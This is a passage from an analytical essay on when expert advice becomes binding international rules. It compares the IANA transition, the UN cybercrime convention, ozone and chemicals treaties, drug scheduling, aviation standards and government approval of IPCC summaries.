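- The regional registries that hand out network addresses proposed a contract with ICANN that set out the required level of service. Their team published two drafts for comment and delivered the final version on the day of the deadline.
- The domain name group had 152 members and participants, held more than 100 calls and meetings, and missed the deadline by five months. It first proposed an independent company to take over NTIA's role, but dropped the idea after public comments showed too little support. The group then compared seven models with the help of lawyers and chose a subsidiary of ICANN that could be separated from it later if necessary.

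The domain name group also made its plan conditional on reforms at ICANN, including a power for the community to remove the board. A second working group drafted the reforms. In June 2016 NTIA published its assessment of the whole package against the conditions it had set, and it let its contract with ICANN expire on 30 September. The new duties came from contracts and ICANN's bylaws, and no government signed or ratified a treaty.

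Caeiro and colleagues call the IGF "a critical component" in the plan's development and success. They argue that people could discuss the handover there without putting an official position on record, and that this softened entrenched views. An interviewee from African civil society said that ICANN could not have held the same debate about the handover's politics on its own. The best evidence comes from a North American official who described talking to people at the forum, sitting in on sessions and drawing on both in policy recommendations. Another interviewee doubted that the handover would have happened without the IGF.

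The documents support a smaller claim about the IGF's influence. The coordination group's account of how the three communities reached agreement describes mailing lists, conference calls, public comments and meetings of the registries, but no IGF session. Only one annual IGF took place between the American announcement and the publication of the combined plan, in Istanbul in September 2014, and it ended just before the coordination group asked for proposals. The next, in November 2015, came in time for the work on ICANN's accountability, and there were regional forums throughout. These meetings could well have helped drafters learn what others would accept, but by NTIA's count the drafting took more than 600 meetings and calls, 33,000 emails and 26,000 working hours.

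Caeiro and colleagues also counted how often the IGF's annual reports mention IANA. Mentions peaked in 2014 and fell to zero after the handover, which they read as a sign that everyone had accepted the result. But people would have talked about the announcement in 2014 whether or not the talk changed anyone's mind, and they may have stopped because the matter was closed. Acceptance was not universal in Washington, where the House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2015 to secure congressional oversight of any handover, according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*.

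The comparison with Dubai also weakens the argument. Caeiro and colleagues contrast the breakdown there with the gradual progress on IANA, and give the IGF some of the credit for the difference. But the IGF had met seven times before the Dubai treaty was put to governments, and oversight of the internet had often been on its agenda. The change by 2014 was in the American position. The United States had planned since 1998, eight years before the first IGF, to leave the domain name system to the private sector. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made the country's special role harder to defend, and that October the heads of ICANN and other technical bodies called for faster internationalisation. The IGF probably made the handover easier, but the study doesn't show that it was essential.

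### The norm against attacking the internet's public core

In 2015 the Dutch academic Dennis Broeders argued in *The Public Core of the Internet* that the internet's main protocols and infrastructure were a global public good, and that states should therefore agree not to interfere with them, even for reasons of national security. He wrote it for a council that advises the Dutch government, and no international body had asked for it. The Dutch government took up the idea of the public core in its diplomacy.

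It also supported the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a private body of former ministers, officials, engineers and academics. In November 2017 the commission put the idea into words that governments could adopt: states and others should not carry out or knowingly allow activity that "intentionally and substantially damages the general availability or integrity" of the public core. The commission later specified what the core includes, such as the systems for routing traffic, the domain name system and the cables. Governments needed this definition to know what they would be promising to leave alone.

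The phrase soon appeared in EU law. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 requires the EU's cybersecurity agency to help governments develop policies to sustain "the general availability or integrity of the public core of the open internet". The NIS 2 directive of 2022 requires member states to include such a policy in their national cybersecurity strategies. The shared wording is strong evidence of a link to the commission's work. The idea also had an advocate inside the legislature, because one member of the commission, Marietje Schaake, sat in the European Parliament while it was considering the Cybersecurity Act.

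Broeders and the commission wanted states to refrain from attacks, but the EU laws tell an agency and national governments to plan for protection. Neither law bans damaging another country's part of the core, so the main point of what Broeders and the commission proposed was lost when the EU made binding rules.

At the UN, the norm influenced the wording of a report, but the report is not binding. In March 2021 a working group open to all member states adopted the report by consensus, expressing concern about attacks on technical infrastructure essential to "the general availability or integrity of the Internet". Governments used the commission's test but left out the term "public core". They are still discussing voluntary norms in a permanent UN body, which held its first substantive meeting in July 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* lists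 the norms on the programme for 21 July and a dialogue with stakeholders the next day.

### Security researchers and the UN cybercrime convention

Security researchers look for weaknesses in computer systems so that someone can repair them before criminals find them. To do this, they sometimes enter a system without permission, as criminals do. When governments negotiated a UN convention against cybercrime, researchers feared it would spread laws that fail to distinguish researchers from criminals.

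Russia had initiated the convention, and a committee of governments negotiated it. In February 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, sent the committee a statement on behalf of 124 signatories, among them leading cryptographers and the founder of the DEF CON hacker conference. The statement went through the draft article by article and proposed specific changes. Technology companies and campaigners also sent warnings, including Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Open letter of the multistakeholder community to the Chair of AHC*. Accredited organisations could submit papers and speak, but governments controlled the drafting.

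The UN General Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024. The table compares the main requests with the adopted text. The articles on these offences are numbered one higher in the adopted text than in the February draft.

| What the researchers requested | What the convention contains |
|---|---|
| An explicit exemption for good-faith security research | No exemption |
| Illegal access only where there is intent to damage, defraud or harm | States may require dishonest or criminal intent, but need not |
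| Illegal access only where someone bypasses effective security measures | States may require the bypassing of security measures, but need not |
| Interference with data only where it causes serious harm | States may require serious harm, but need not |
| A search for the most suitable country to prosecute | States consult to coordinate their actions |
| No power to make individuals help the police search a system | The power remains |
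| Cooperation only on crimes that the convention defines | Cooperation extends to electronic evidence of other serious crimes |

The researchers lost on nearly every point. SIIA, an American software industry association, complained in its *Industry Letter UN Convention Against Cybercrime* (2024) that Articles 7 to 10 lack a good-faith exception and "do not require criminal intent". The offences do require a person to act intentionally and without right, so an accident is not a crime under the convention. But a researcher who deliberately tests a hospital's server without permission also acts intentionally, and the convention lets a state prosecute the researcher even if the only aim was to warn the hospital.

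The treaty gives security researchers two partial protections. A separate article on hacking tools does not impose liability for tools meant for authorised testing, but the February draft already limited that offence to criminal purposes, and the researchers were concerned about work done without prior authorisation. Under Article 53, in the chapter on prevention, preventive measures may include recognising the contributions of security researchers, to the extent that domestic law permits their activities. Although the treaty is binding, this wording creates no obligation, and it is unclear whether it came from the researchers' statement.

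UN Geneva's *UN General Assembly adopts milestone cybercrime treaty* (2024) notes that campaigners, security specialists, academics and companies contributed to the treaty that governments negotiated. The security researchers still did not get what they wanted, and the reasons are uncertain. By their own account, the core offences closely followed the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, so many governments would have had to reopen wording already in their laws. Western delegations were also resisting Russian proposals on "extremism" and "subversion", which perhaps left them little bargaining power to use for the researchers. Those proposals did not make it into the treaty, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Having a sympathetic government was not enough either. The United States let the convention pass without a vote, although a piece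 in CyberScoop argued that it conflicts with US federal policies protecting good-faith research.

In June 2026 Estonia became the 78th state to sign the convention, according to RAPSI's *Estonia Has Signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2026). The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state joins as a full party, according to UNODC, the UN's crime agency. Researchers may get another chance to be heard, but in January 2026 governments failed to agree on how non-governmental groups may take part in the conference that will oversee the convention, according to Anjum and Abdalla's *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (2026). A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a supplementary protocol, which Propp, in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026), sees as an opening for Russia to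 pursue control of information.

### What five cases can support

The episodes differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate a cause.

| Episode | Mandate for the experts | Drafting role | Deadline | Sponsor state | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group, 2005 | From a summit | Experts and officials wrote the report together | The Tunis summit | No single one | Wording |
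| Dubai, 2012 | None | Through national delegations only | End of a two-week conference | The United States and allies | Wording, with doubtful influence |
| IANA, 2016 | From the US government | Wrote the plan | Contract expiry, which could be extended | The United States | Obligation by contract, then compliance |
| Public core | None from the UN or EU | Wrote the norm but not the laws | None | The Netherlands | Obligation in the EU, wording at the UN |
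| Cybercrime, 2024 | Accreditation to comment | None | UN timetable, which slipped | None that secured the exemption | Attention |

Deadlines explain little about when experts had influence. Experts got little from the two treaty negotiations, which both had deadlines, while the public core norm advanced without one. Experts didn't need a formal mandate either, since Broeders and the commission had none from the bodies that later used their words.

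Drafting looks more promising, because experts did best where they wrote text that others could adopt unchanged. The security researchers are a partial exception, because they also proposed precise changes. The pattern may be misleading, though, because governments may hand over the drafting when they already expect to accept the result. In that case, the drafting role reflects their willingness rather than causing the outcome. The United States, for example, invited outsiders to write the IANA plan after it had decided to give up its oversight role and had ruled out the options it disliked.

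The working group offers a cleaner comparison, because its members, mandate and deadline were the same for everything it wrote. Governments copied its definition but rejected all of its models for oversight. Its members had agreed on the definition but not on the models, and the state that held the oversight power had already refused to give it up. Nine years later that state changed its mind, and a plan that outsiders had written took effect. These two episodes are good evidence that a mandate and a place in the drafting do not let experts overcome a determined government that controls what is being negotiated. They can't show how much either would help when governments are merely undecided.

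Five well-known cases also can't show how often experts succeed, because they exclude proposals that left no trace. Nor do they show what happens when governments have a duty to respond to experts. The closest example is NTIA publishing its reasons for accepting the IANA plan, but NTIA had itself chosen the conditions the plan had to meet. In the cybercrime talks, no rule required governments to tell 124 signatories why they had rejected an exemption.

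## What happens when a treaty makes governments answer expert findings?

Treaties on the ozone layer, toxic chemicals, drugs and civil aviation come close to giving experts a right to an answer, which the security researchers in the cybercrime talks did not have. Each treaty puts expert findings before a body that can change binding rules, and sets how that body decides and when a change takes effect. None fully requires a response, because a body that rejects a recommendation does not have to give reasons. But governments find it harder to ignore experts under these treaties than they did in New Delhi.

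### How ozone limits tighten without ratification

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) committed governments only to halving their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But Article 6 also requires member states to assess the treaty's limits at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels then have a year to report.

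Three panels now do this work, one on the atmosphere, one on the effects of ozone loss, and one on technology and economics. The technology panel strongly influences what governments think they can afford because its members, many of them from industry, judge whether a substitute works and what it costs.

The parties can then tighten the limits through the adjustment procedure in Article 2.9. A proposal must reach all parties at least six months before the meeting. The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, they may adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The decision normally takes effect six months after the official notice, and it binds every party, including any that voted against it, without needing ratification by any parliament.

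Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol can take effect within months. Governments adopted the first ones in London on 29 June 1990, and they entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Meeting of the Parties' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Some changes are small, such as one in the 1995 *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* that replaces "three point one" with "two point eight" in the limit on HCFCs, which companies were using in place of CFCs. Governments also made much larger changes, and by 1992 they had brought forward the end of CFC production in industrial countries to 1996, except for essential uses and some supply to developing countries. They adjusted the limits at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018.

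The procedure covers only substances the treaty already controls. When governments decided in 2016 to cut HFCs, another family of substitutes that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, they needed an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Article 2.9 also requires governments only to assess the limits. They "may decide" to change them, so they could lawfully keep a limit that a report had found far too loose.

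The governments have made every adjustment so far by consensus. The threat of a vote may have persuaded reluctant governments to agree, or they might have agreed without it.

### Was ozone just an easy problem?

The United Nations (2018) expects the ozone layer to recover by around the middle of the century. Governments had an easy choice, though, which weakens the common argument that the treaty proves they will follow scientists if the procedure is right. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, a year before the treaty. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the benefits to the United States of cutting CFCs far exceeded the costs even if it acted alone. If so, it had reason to cut them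 without a procedure that made it listen to scientists.

The treaty also made staying out expensive and joining cheaper, through provisions unrelated to expert advice. Parties restrict trade in the controlled substances with non-parties, and developing countries got a ten-year delay and a fund to help pay for the change.

The objection is weaker when applied to cheap substitutes. In 1987 many users of CFCs, such as the makers of refrigerators and circuit boards, had no tested replacement. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit for the later cuts to the technology panels, where engineers from companies that used CFCs compared results and found that they could stop using them faster than anyone had assumed. If Parson is right, the expert procedure helped produce the substitutes. However, the engineers had a reason to search only because governments had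 already adopted limits.

Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, went through the same panels and decision rule as CFCs, but farmers had more trouble replacing it than manufacturers had replacing CFCs. Industrial countries were supposed to end most uses by 2005, but American strawberry growers kept getting exemptions for more than a decade, and the treaty still lets exporters fumigate shipments with it. Costs and interests therefore mattered a great deal even under a good procedure. The procedure probably affected how fast governments acted once they were willing to act.

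### Two chemicals treaties with different decision rules

To separate the effects of a treaty's procedure from those of the problem it addresses, we would compare cases where similar experts advise similar governments under different rules. Two treaties on toxic chemicals come close to this. The Stockholm Convention restricts or bans persistent organic pollutants, which last for years in the environment, travel long distances and build up in animals and people. The Rotterdam Convention lists hazardous chemicals without banning them, and each country can decide whether to accept imports of anything on the list, a system known as prior informed consent.

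Each treaty has a committee of experts whom governments designate. Article 8 of the *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001) sets out the route to a listing:

1. A government proposes a chemical, and the secretariat checks that the file is complete.
2. The committee decides whether the chemical meets the screening criteria, such as how long it persists and how far it travels.
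3. If it does, the committee writes a risk profile, takes comments from governments and observers, and decides whether the likely harm warrants global action. Lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to stop.
4. The committee evaluates possible controls and recommends whether governments should consider a listing.
5. The Conference of the Parties, where all the member governments meet, "shall decide, in a precautionary manner" whether to list the chemical and how to control it.

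The committee can adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds vote, so one expert can't block it. If the committee sets a proposal aside twice, a government can challenge the decision.

The Rotterdam route starts from national law. Once countries in two different regions have banned or severely restricted a chemical, the committee checks whether their notifications of those decisions meet the treaty's criteria. In September 2025 it reviewed 35 notifications on 18 pesticides and found that many fell short, often because the country had not evaluated the risk under its own conditions of use, according to the SDG Knowledge Hub's *CRC 21 Advances Work on Pesticides Amid Evolving HHPs Governance Landscape*. If two notifications pass, the committee recommends listing the chemical and the conference decides whether to do so.

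The treaties differ most in the last step. Under the Stockholm Convention, governments try for consensus but can list a chemical by a three-fourths vote. Adoption is opt-out, so the listing binds each party after a year unless that party has objected in writing. A state can also declare, when it joins, that such changes will bind it only if it accepts each one. Under the Rotterdam Convention, the conference can list a chemical only by consensus, and the listing then binds every party from the same date, according to the convention's *Amendments*.

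By the end of the 2025 conferences, governments in the Stockholm Convention had listed all 25 new chemicals their committee had recommended. This count combines decisions noted in the treaty's annex with those in *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental meetings. The Bulletin gives a total of 19, which appears to leave out the six listed in 2023 and 2025. Governments in the Rotterdam Convention had listed 20 of 28 recommended chemicals, or 71 percent, based on the convention's *Information archive of the chemicals recommended for listing in Annex III* and later decisions. One group of chemicals appears twice in the 28 because governments listed it first as a pesticide and later as an industrial chemical.

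The gap is much wider at any single conference, because blocked chemicals return to the Rotterdam agenda each time.

| Conference | Stockholm: new chemicals listed, of those recommended | Rotterdam: chemicals listed, of those on the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 8 |
| 2019 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 7 |
| 2022 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 7 |
| 2023 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 7 |
| 2025 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 |

Governments followed the advice less closely than the perfect Stockholm score suggests. In 2022, the Stockholm Convention's *Decision SC-10/13* listed PFHxS, a chemical used in stain-resistant coatings, without exemptions, as the committee had recommended. Three years later, governments banned the pesticide chlorpyrifos but exempted a long list of uses. India had opposed the listing and sought exemptions well beyond the experts' advice, according to Down To Earth's *India opposes inclusion of insecticide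 Chlorpyrifos at Stockholm Convention*. The committee had considered many of the exemptions requested that year unnecessary, and one delegate told Earth Negotiations Bulletin that the requests made the committee's work "seem irrelevant". The EU asked governments to stop requesting such exemptions, although it had itself requested defence exemptions for another chemical.

Experts can also pass on a mistake. In 2023 governments banned UV-328, a plastic additive, after the airline industry had assured the committee that it was already switching to alternatives. The industry was wrong, and the additive turned up in nearly 4,000 planes destined for more than 60 countries, at eight or nine grams a plane. Several governments opted out of the ban. In 2025 the conference reopened a listing for the first time and added an exemption for aircraft, which will expire by the end of 2030. The procedure worked,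 but only because governments were willing to reopen a settled decision.

Governments in the Stockholm Convention have outvoted an objector once. In 2015 India blocked consensus on listing pentachlorophenol, a pesticide and wood preservative, and the conference decided by vote for the first time, according to the Council of the European Union (2015). Switzerland called the vote, and the ban passed with 94 in favour, two against and eight abstentions, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Toxic pesticide globally banned after UN negotiations*. The EU, which was on the winning side, expressed "deep regret" that a vote had been necessary, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. India had declared on joining that new listings would bind it only with its consent, so the vote did not oblige it to ban the chemical.

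### Nineteen years of white asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a mineral fibre that builders in many countries still use in cement roofing. It causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. In 2006 the Rotterdam conference agreed that chrysotile met all the criteria for listing, but did not list it because Canada, then a large exporter, and several other countries objected.

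Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam opposed listing chrysotile asbestos at the 2011 conference (Insurance Journal, 2011), while the EU, Australia and Chile were among those in favour. Canada's last asbestos mines stopped work that year, and in 2012 its government said it would no longer block the listing. Chrysotile still was not listed, because a majority was not enough and Russia, the largest producer, had joined the treaty and took up the opposition. In May 2025, at the tenth conference to consider chrysotile, six governments opposed the listing and the item moved to the next agenda.

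These governments accepted the experts' finding in 2006 and have considered it ten times, as they are required to do. A single objection can still stop them from acting on it, even though the only question is whether exporters must respect an importing country's decision about a known carcinogen.

Other governments have tried to get around the veto. In 2016, African states proposed changing the rule for amending the annexes, but they withdrew the proposal in 2019. Switzerland, Australia and Mali then proposed a second list for chemicals blocked by a veto, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments*, though Mali later dropped out. States that ratified the change could have added chemicals to the new list by a three-fourths vote, and the others could have kept the existing rules. The sponsors could put the proposal to a vote because amending the treaty requires only a three-fourths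 majority, while adding a chemical to the existing list requires consensus. In May 2023 it got 92 of 132 votes, seven too few, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* (2023).

In 2025 Kazakhstan, one of the objectors in 2011, proposed instead that the conference be allowed to drop any item it had failed to complete after three ordinary meetings. This would have let the conference drop chrysotile. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate.

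### How much does the decision rule explain?

The Stockholm and Rotterdam treaties have a lot in common, which makes them useful to compare. Most governments belong to both treaties, which had 186 and 167 parties in 2025. One secretariat serves both, and since 2013 their conferences have met together, often with the same delegates. Governments nominate the experts on both treaties' committees. A general decline in respect for science, or a bad year for diplomacy, would affect both treaties.

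Governments do not always agree to weak rules more readily than strong ones. The Stockholm Convention, which bans chemicals, has a better record of agreement than the Rotterdam Convention, which mostly shares information about them.

Chlorpyrifos provides the closest comparison. On 4 May 2025, governments agreed to eliminate it under the Stockholm Convention. On 8 May, in the same building, they failed to agree to make exporters share information about it under the Rotterdam Convention, because Russia disputed that it met the criteria. The comparison is still not quite fair, because some delegates thought that the ban made a second listing unnecessary or might interfere with it.

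The treaties differ in more than their decision rules, and the most important other difference is probably the chemicals they consider. Between 2017 and 2025, 19 chemicals came before the Rotterdam conference. Governments agreed to list four of the five that were also on the Stockholm lists, but only seven of the other 14. A chemical that most countries are already giving up is easier to list under any treaty, and chrysotile, a mineral, could never have come before the Stockholm committee. So some of the gap would remain if the two treaties swapped rules.

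Stockholm also gives an unwilling government more ways to accept a listing. It can get an exemption, opt out or, if it is a developing country, apply for money through the treaty's financial mechanism, which Rotterdam lacks. The totals don't show whether voting, opting out, exemptions or money made the difference, because Stockholm has all four. Only one of its 25 listings went to a vote, so any wider effect of voting must have come through the threat of it.

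The experts' evidence differs too. Brazil complained in 2025 that the Rotterdam committee keeps recommending chemicals on the basis of national decisions that "clearly lack in quality". The committee's many refusals suggest that it does check their quality. Argentina has argued that a Rotterdam listing works like a ban, because private certification bodies then refuse to certify farmers who use the chemical. Observers replied that the certifiers had often listed the pesticides before the treaty did. If Argentina is even partly right, the Rotterdam rule is stronger than its text suggests.

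Governments did not dispute the science behind every blocked chemical, which makes my reading of the two treaties harder to defend. They agreed that acetochlor (a weedkiller), fenthion (an insecticide) and chrysotile met the criteria, then failed to list them. It took ten years for every government to consent to listing fenthion. The consensus rule explains why a handful of governments can block a listing, though it doesn't explain their reasons for wanting to.

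### Drug scheduling and the cannabis vote

In drug control, governments can't put off an answer so easily. Two UN treaties, from 1961 and 1971, sort drugs into schedules, lists that determine how strictly countries must control them. The World Health Organization (WHO) convenes a committee of experts to review a drug's harms and medical uses. WHO then sends a recommendation to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, where 53 governments vote on it.

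Under the 1971 treaty, WHO's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the Commission may also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors. Governments can therefore reject a recommendation without disputing the experts' medical and scientific findings. A change needs the votes of two-thirds of the Commission's members under the 1971 treaty, but only a simple majority of those voting under the 1961 treaty.

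The best-known test concerned cannabis. Since 1961 the older treaty had listed it in both Schedule I and Schedule IV, which is for especially dangerous drugs with little medical value. WHO's experts concluded that cannabis was not particularly liable to produce ill effects like those of the other Schedule IV drugs, and that cannabis preparations had shown therapeutic potential, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs approves WHO recommendation removing cannabis from list* (2020). In January 2019 WHO sent the Commission eight recommendations on cannabis and related substances.

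The Commission took almost two years to vote. In March 2020 it recalled its mandate to vote on such recommendations but postponed the decision until December because they were complex (Commission on Narcotic Drugs, *2020 CND Decision 63-14*, 2020). In the meantime it held meetings with more than 600 experts from over 100 countries. On 2 December 2020 it removed cannabis from Schedule IV by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. Canada and Germany voted in favour, but so did India, Jamaica and Morocco (Commission on Narcotic Drugs, 2021).

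The Commission followed only one of the eight recommendations, according to UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020). That change had a limited effect because cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so countries must still control it as strictly as other drugs in that schedule.

That share is not typical of drug scheduling. In March 2025 the Commission accepted all six recommendations before it, four of them on nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids that can be stronger than fentanyl. Hardly any government has farmers, patients or voters who want to keep nitazenes legal. With cannabis, governments had decades of national policy to defend, but also new medical or commercial markets. The duty to vote was the same in both years, so the drugs under review must account for most of the difference.

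The duty did make each government vote publicly. Cannabis was removed from Schedule IV even though 25 governments voted to keep it there, whereas six governments can keep asbestos off a list for years.

### Aviation standards

Civil aviation has the most experience with letting a technical body write rules for nearly every country. Governments signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago in 1944, and it has 193 parties. Its main text contains little engineering, and the technical rules are in 19 annexes, which cover subjects such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and accident investigation.

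The Air Navigation Commission, whose members are aviation specialists nominated by governments, recommends changes to the convention's annexes. Under Article 54, the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, made up of 36 elected governments, must consider these recommendations and act on them. The Council adopts a change by a two-thirds vote. The change then goes to all 193 states and becomes effective within about three months, or later if the Council decides, unless a majority of states register disapproval. Blocking a change is therefore very hard, because opponents would have to organise 97 governments in a few months.

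Under Article 38, each state can then follow the standard or notify the organisation of how its own practice differs. When an existing standard changes, the state has 60 days to give this notice. The Council must tell every other state about any difference. Lawyers still argue about how binding the standards are, since a state can lawfully depart from them, but doing so may be expensive. Other countries are obliged to recognise a state's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if its requirements meet the minimum standards, so a state that falls short risks having its aircraft turned away.

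The aviation system depends on honest reporting, and audits have found that many states fail to disclose where their rules differ from the international standards. It has an unusual advantage, because every country with an airline wants its planes to land safely abroad and foreign planes to arrive safely at home. Aviation is good evidence that governments will accept technical rules they did not each negotiate, but weak evidence that they would do so in areas where they compete.

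### Votes, vetoes and ways out

The treaties differ on whether governments must take up the advice, how many of them must agree, and whether a government that disagrees can stay out. People often confuse these three points.

| System | What governments must do with the advice | Decision rule | Way out for one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustments | Reassess the limits at least every four years | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of developing and other countries | None, short of leaving |
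| Stockholm listings | Decide whether to list | Consensus, or three-fourths | Object within a year, or accept each listing separately |
| Rotterdam listings | Decide whether to list | Consensus only | None after adoption |
| Drugs, 1961 treaty | Vote | Simple majority | None |
| Drugs, 1971 treaty | Vote | Two-thirds of members | Partial, with written reasons |
| Aviation annexes | Consider and act | Two-thirds of the Council | Notify differences |

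A duty to decide has little force if no vote can end the matter. Under both the Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, governments "shall decide" on each chemical, but when they disagree under Rotterdam, they put it on the next meeting's agenda. As a result, they have never legally rejected the proposal to list chrysotile asbestos. A deadline would help only if the treaty also required something to happen once the deadline passed, such as a vote.

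Governments seem to want the power either to block a decision or to opt out of it afterwards. The Rotterdam Convention has no opt-out, which makes it easier to understand why its members are attached to consensus. Under the Stockholm Convention, a government can let a chemical be listed because it need not be bound by the listing. The ozone treaty is an exception, because two-thirds of the parties can impose tighter limits on the rest. That vote must include a majority of developing countries and a majority of industrial countries, so neither group can impose limits on the other alone. Developing countries also got more time to comply and a fund to help them pay for it, which made the bargain easier to accept.

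Under opt-out adoption, the states that matter most may be the ones that opt out. A worldwide ban that does not bind a large producer can still help by shrinking that producer's export market, but it differs from the rule the experts recommended. How serious this is depends on the subject. If one country keeps using a local pesticide, most of the harm may stay there, but when one country's emissions thin everyone's ozone layer, the ban could fail in its purpose if the largest producer opts out.

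Governments' formal answers to expert findings rarely include the reasons behind them. Under the 1971 drug treaty, a government that declines to apply certain controls must give its reasons in writing, but the Commission as a whole need not explain why it rejected a recommendation. So we know how 53 governments voted on cannabis, but we have to read their speeches to learn why.

### Evidence from many treaties

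Four systems are too few to show which of these features matters, and they are famous partly because they work. Studies comparing more treaties give us reason to be cautious about all four systems.

Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues studied 14 arrangements in *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002) and found that cooperation went worst where states' interests conflicted and knowledge of the problem was poor. This partly supports the sceptical view of the ozone story, since the kind of problem mattered a great deal. But experts can improve poor knowledge, and the researchers also found that well-designed institutions helped with hard problems.

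In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2011), Helmut Breitmeier, Underdal and Oran Young compared that project's results with those from a second database of 23 environmental regimes. The factors associated with success included decision rules, knowledge of the problem and the distribution of power. These factors worked in combination, so a treaty-writer who copied only the Montreal Protocol's voting rule could not expect the same result. Both databases rely on experts' judgements of how well each regime had worked, and experts who think a treaty succeeded may also remember its science as better than it was.

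A larger review of 224 studies, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) by Steven Hoffman, Prativa Baral and colleagues, is more discouraging. The main exceptions were treaties on trade and finance. In other fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice examined that seemed able to make treaties more effective. The review measured what happened at the compliance stage, after states had joined. Procedures for expert advice mainly affect an earlier stage, when a finding either becomes an obligation or doesn't, and a treaty can do well at one stage and badly at the other.

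The Stockholm Convention may be an example. Its member governments have listed every chemical that their experts put before them, but they didn't agree on a mechanism for dealing with states that break the rules until 2023. They were supposed to stop using PCBs (toxic oils once common in electrical transformers) in equipment by 2025, and that year many expressed serious concern about meeting the deadlines.

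## Should governments help write the experts' conclusions?

The governments that keep chrysotile off the Rotterdam list accepted the experts' finding about it years ago but refuse to act on it. On climate change, governments get involved earlier, reviewing the experts' summary line by line. The experts can't publish it until no government objects.

Officials may be less likely to ignore a report if they can edit it, but they may also weaken it. Governments kept more distance from the UN AI Panel than from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. They have edited the IPCC's summaries since 1990, so researchers have been able to compare the scientists' drafts with the approved versions.

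### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues argued that scientific advice is more likely to lead to action if its users find it relevant, credible and legitimate. Advice is credible if its evidence and reasoning are scientifically sound, and legitimate if the people it affects think the process treated their interests and values fairly. A study by excellent scientists from three rich countries may be credible everywhere and still seem illegitimate to a government that had no say in what they studied. They also warned that raising one of these qualities often lowers another. For example, letting officials comment on a report may make it more relevant to them but less credible to other scientists.

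Steinar Andresen, Tora Skodvin and colleagues examined the same tension in five cases, including whaling, ozone and climate, in *Science and Politics in International Environmental Regimes* (2000). They treated scientific integrity and political involvement as separate things, so a well-designed body could have plenty of both. For instance, it might let governments choose the questions but give them no part in answering them.

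The American political scientist Peter Haas put more weight on independence. In 1992 he described "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share an understanding of a problem and what to do about it, and who gain influence when governments are unsure of their own interests. In *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* (2004) he argued that experts should reach agreement free from political pressure before they take their findings to governments.

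However, governments have a good reason to intervene in the experts' work. If agreed findings limit what a government can defend in a negotiation, changing those findings before publication is easier than disputing them afterwards. Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, found that governments commented most on the parts of an IPCC draft that touched their national interests. This was true of oil producers, and also of countries that eat a lot of beef and countries especially vulnerable to climate change.

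### How the climate panel writes a summary

The IPCC's members are governments, and scientists write its reports without pay. Each assessment takes six or seven years and produces three main reports, on the physical science, on impacts and on cutting emissions (mitigation). A shorter report then combines them.

Governments first agree to produce a report and approve its timetable and outline. The outline contains little more than chapter titles and bullet points, but delegates already argue about it. De Pryck, who observed plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, reports in the chapter *Governmental Approval* that oil-producing countries have opposed the words "fossil fuel" at this stage.

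Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists elected by governments, chooses among them. For the sixth assessment it chose 721 of 2,858 nominees, according to Crippa and Bayer (2026) in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*. The authors write the chapters on their own, often more than 1,000 pages per report. Outside experts and governments send comments, and a smaller team of authors drafts a summary for policymakers that is a few dozen pages long. That team is less international than the IPCC's membership. Hughes (2024) found in *The Politics of Approval* that 60 percent of the summary authors in the last two assessments came from 14 countries, and about a third from the United States, Germany and Britain.

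The approval meeting usually lasts a week. The authors sit on a podium while delegates ask for changes, and judge whether each change fits the underlying report. If a few delegations remain unhappy with a sentence, they meet the authors at the back of the room. If many do, the chair sets up a contact group led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. If the argument can't be settled, governments can agree to delete the sentence or record the disagreement, though De Pryck found that delegates dislike being named in the summary.

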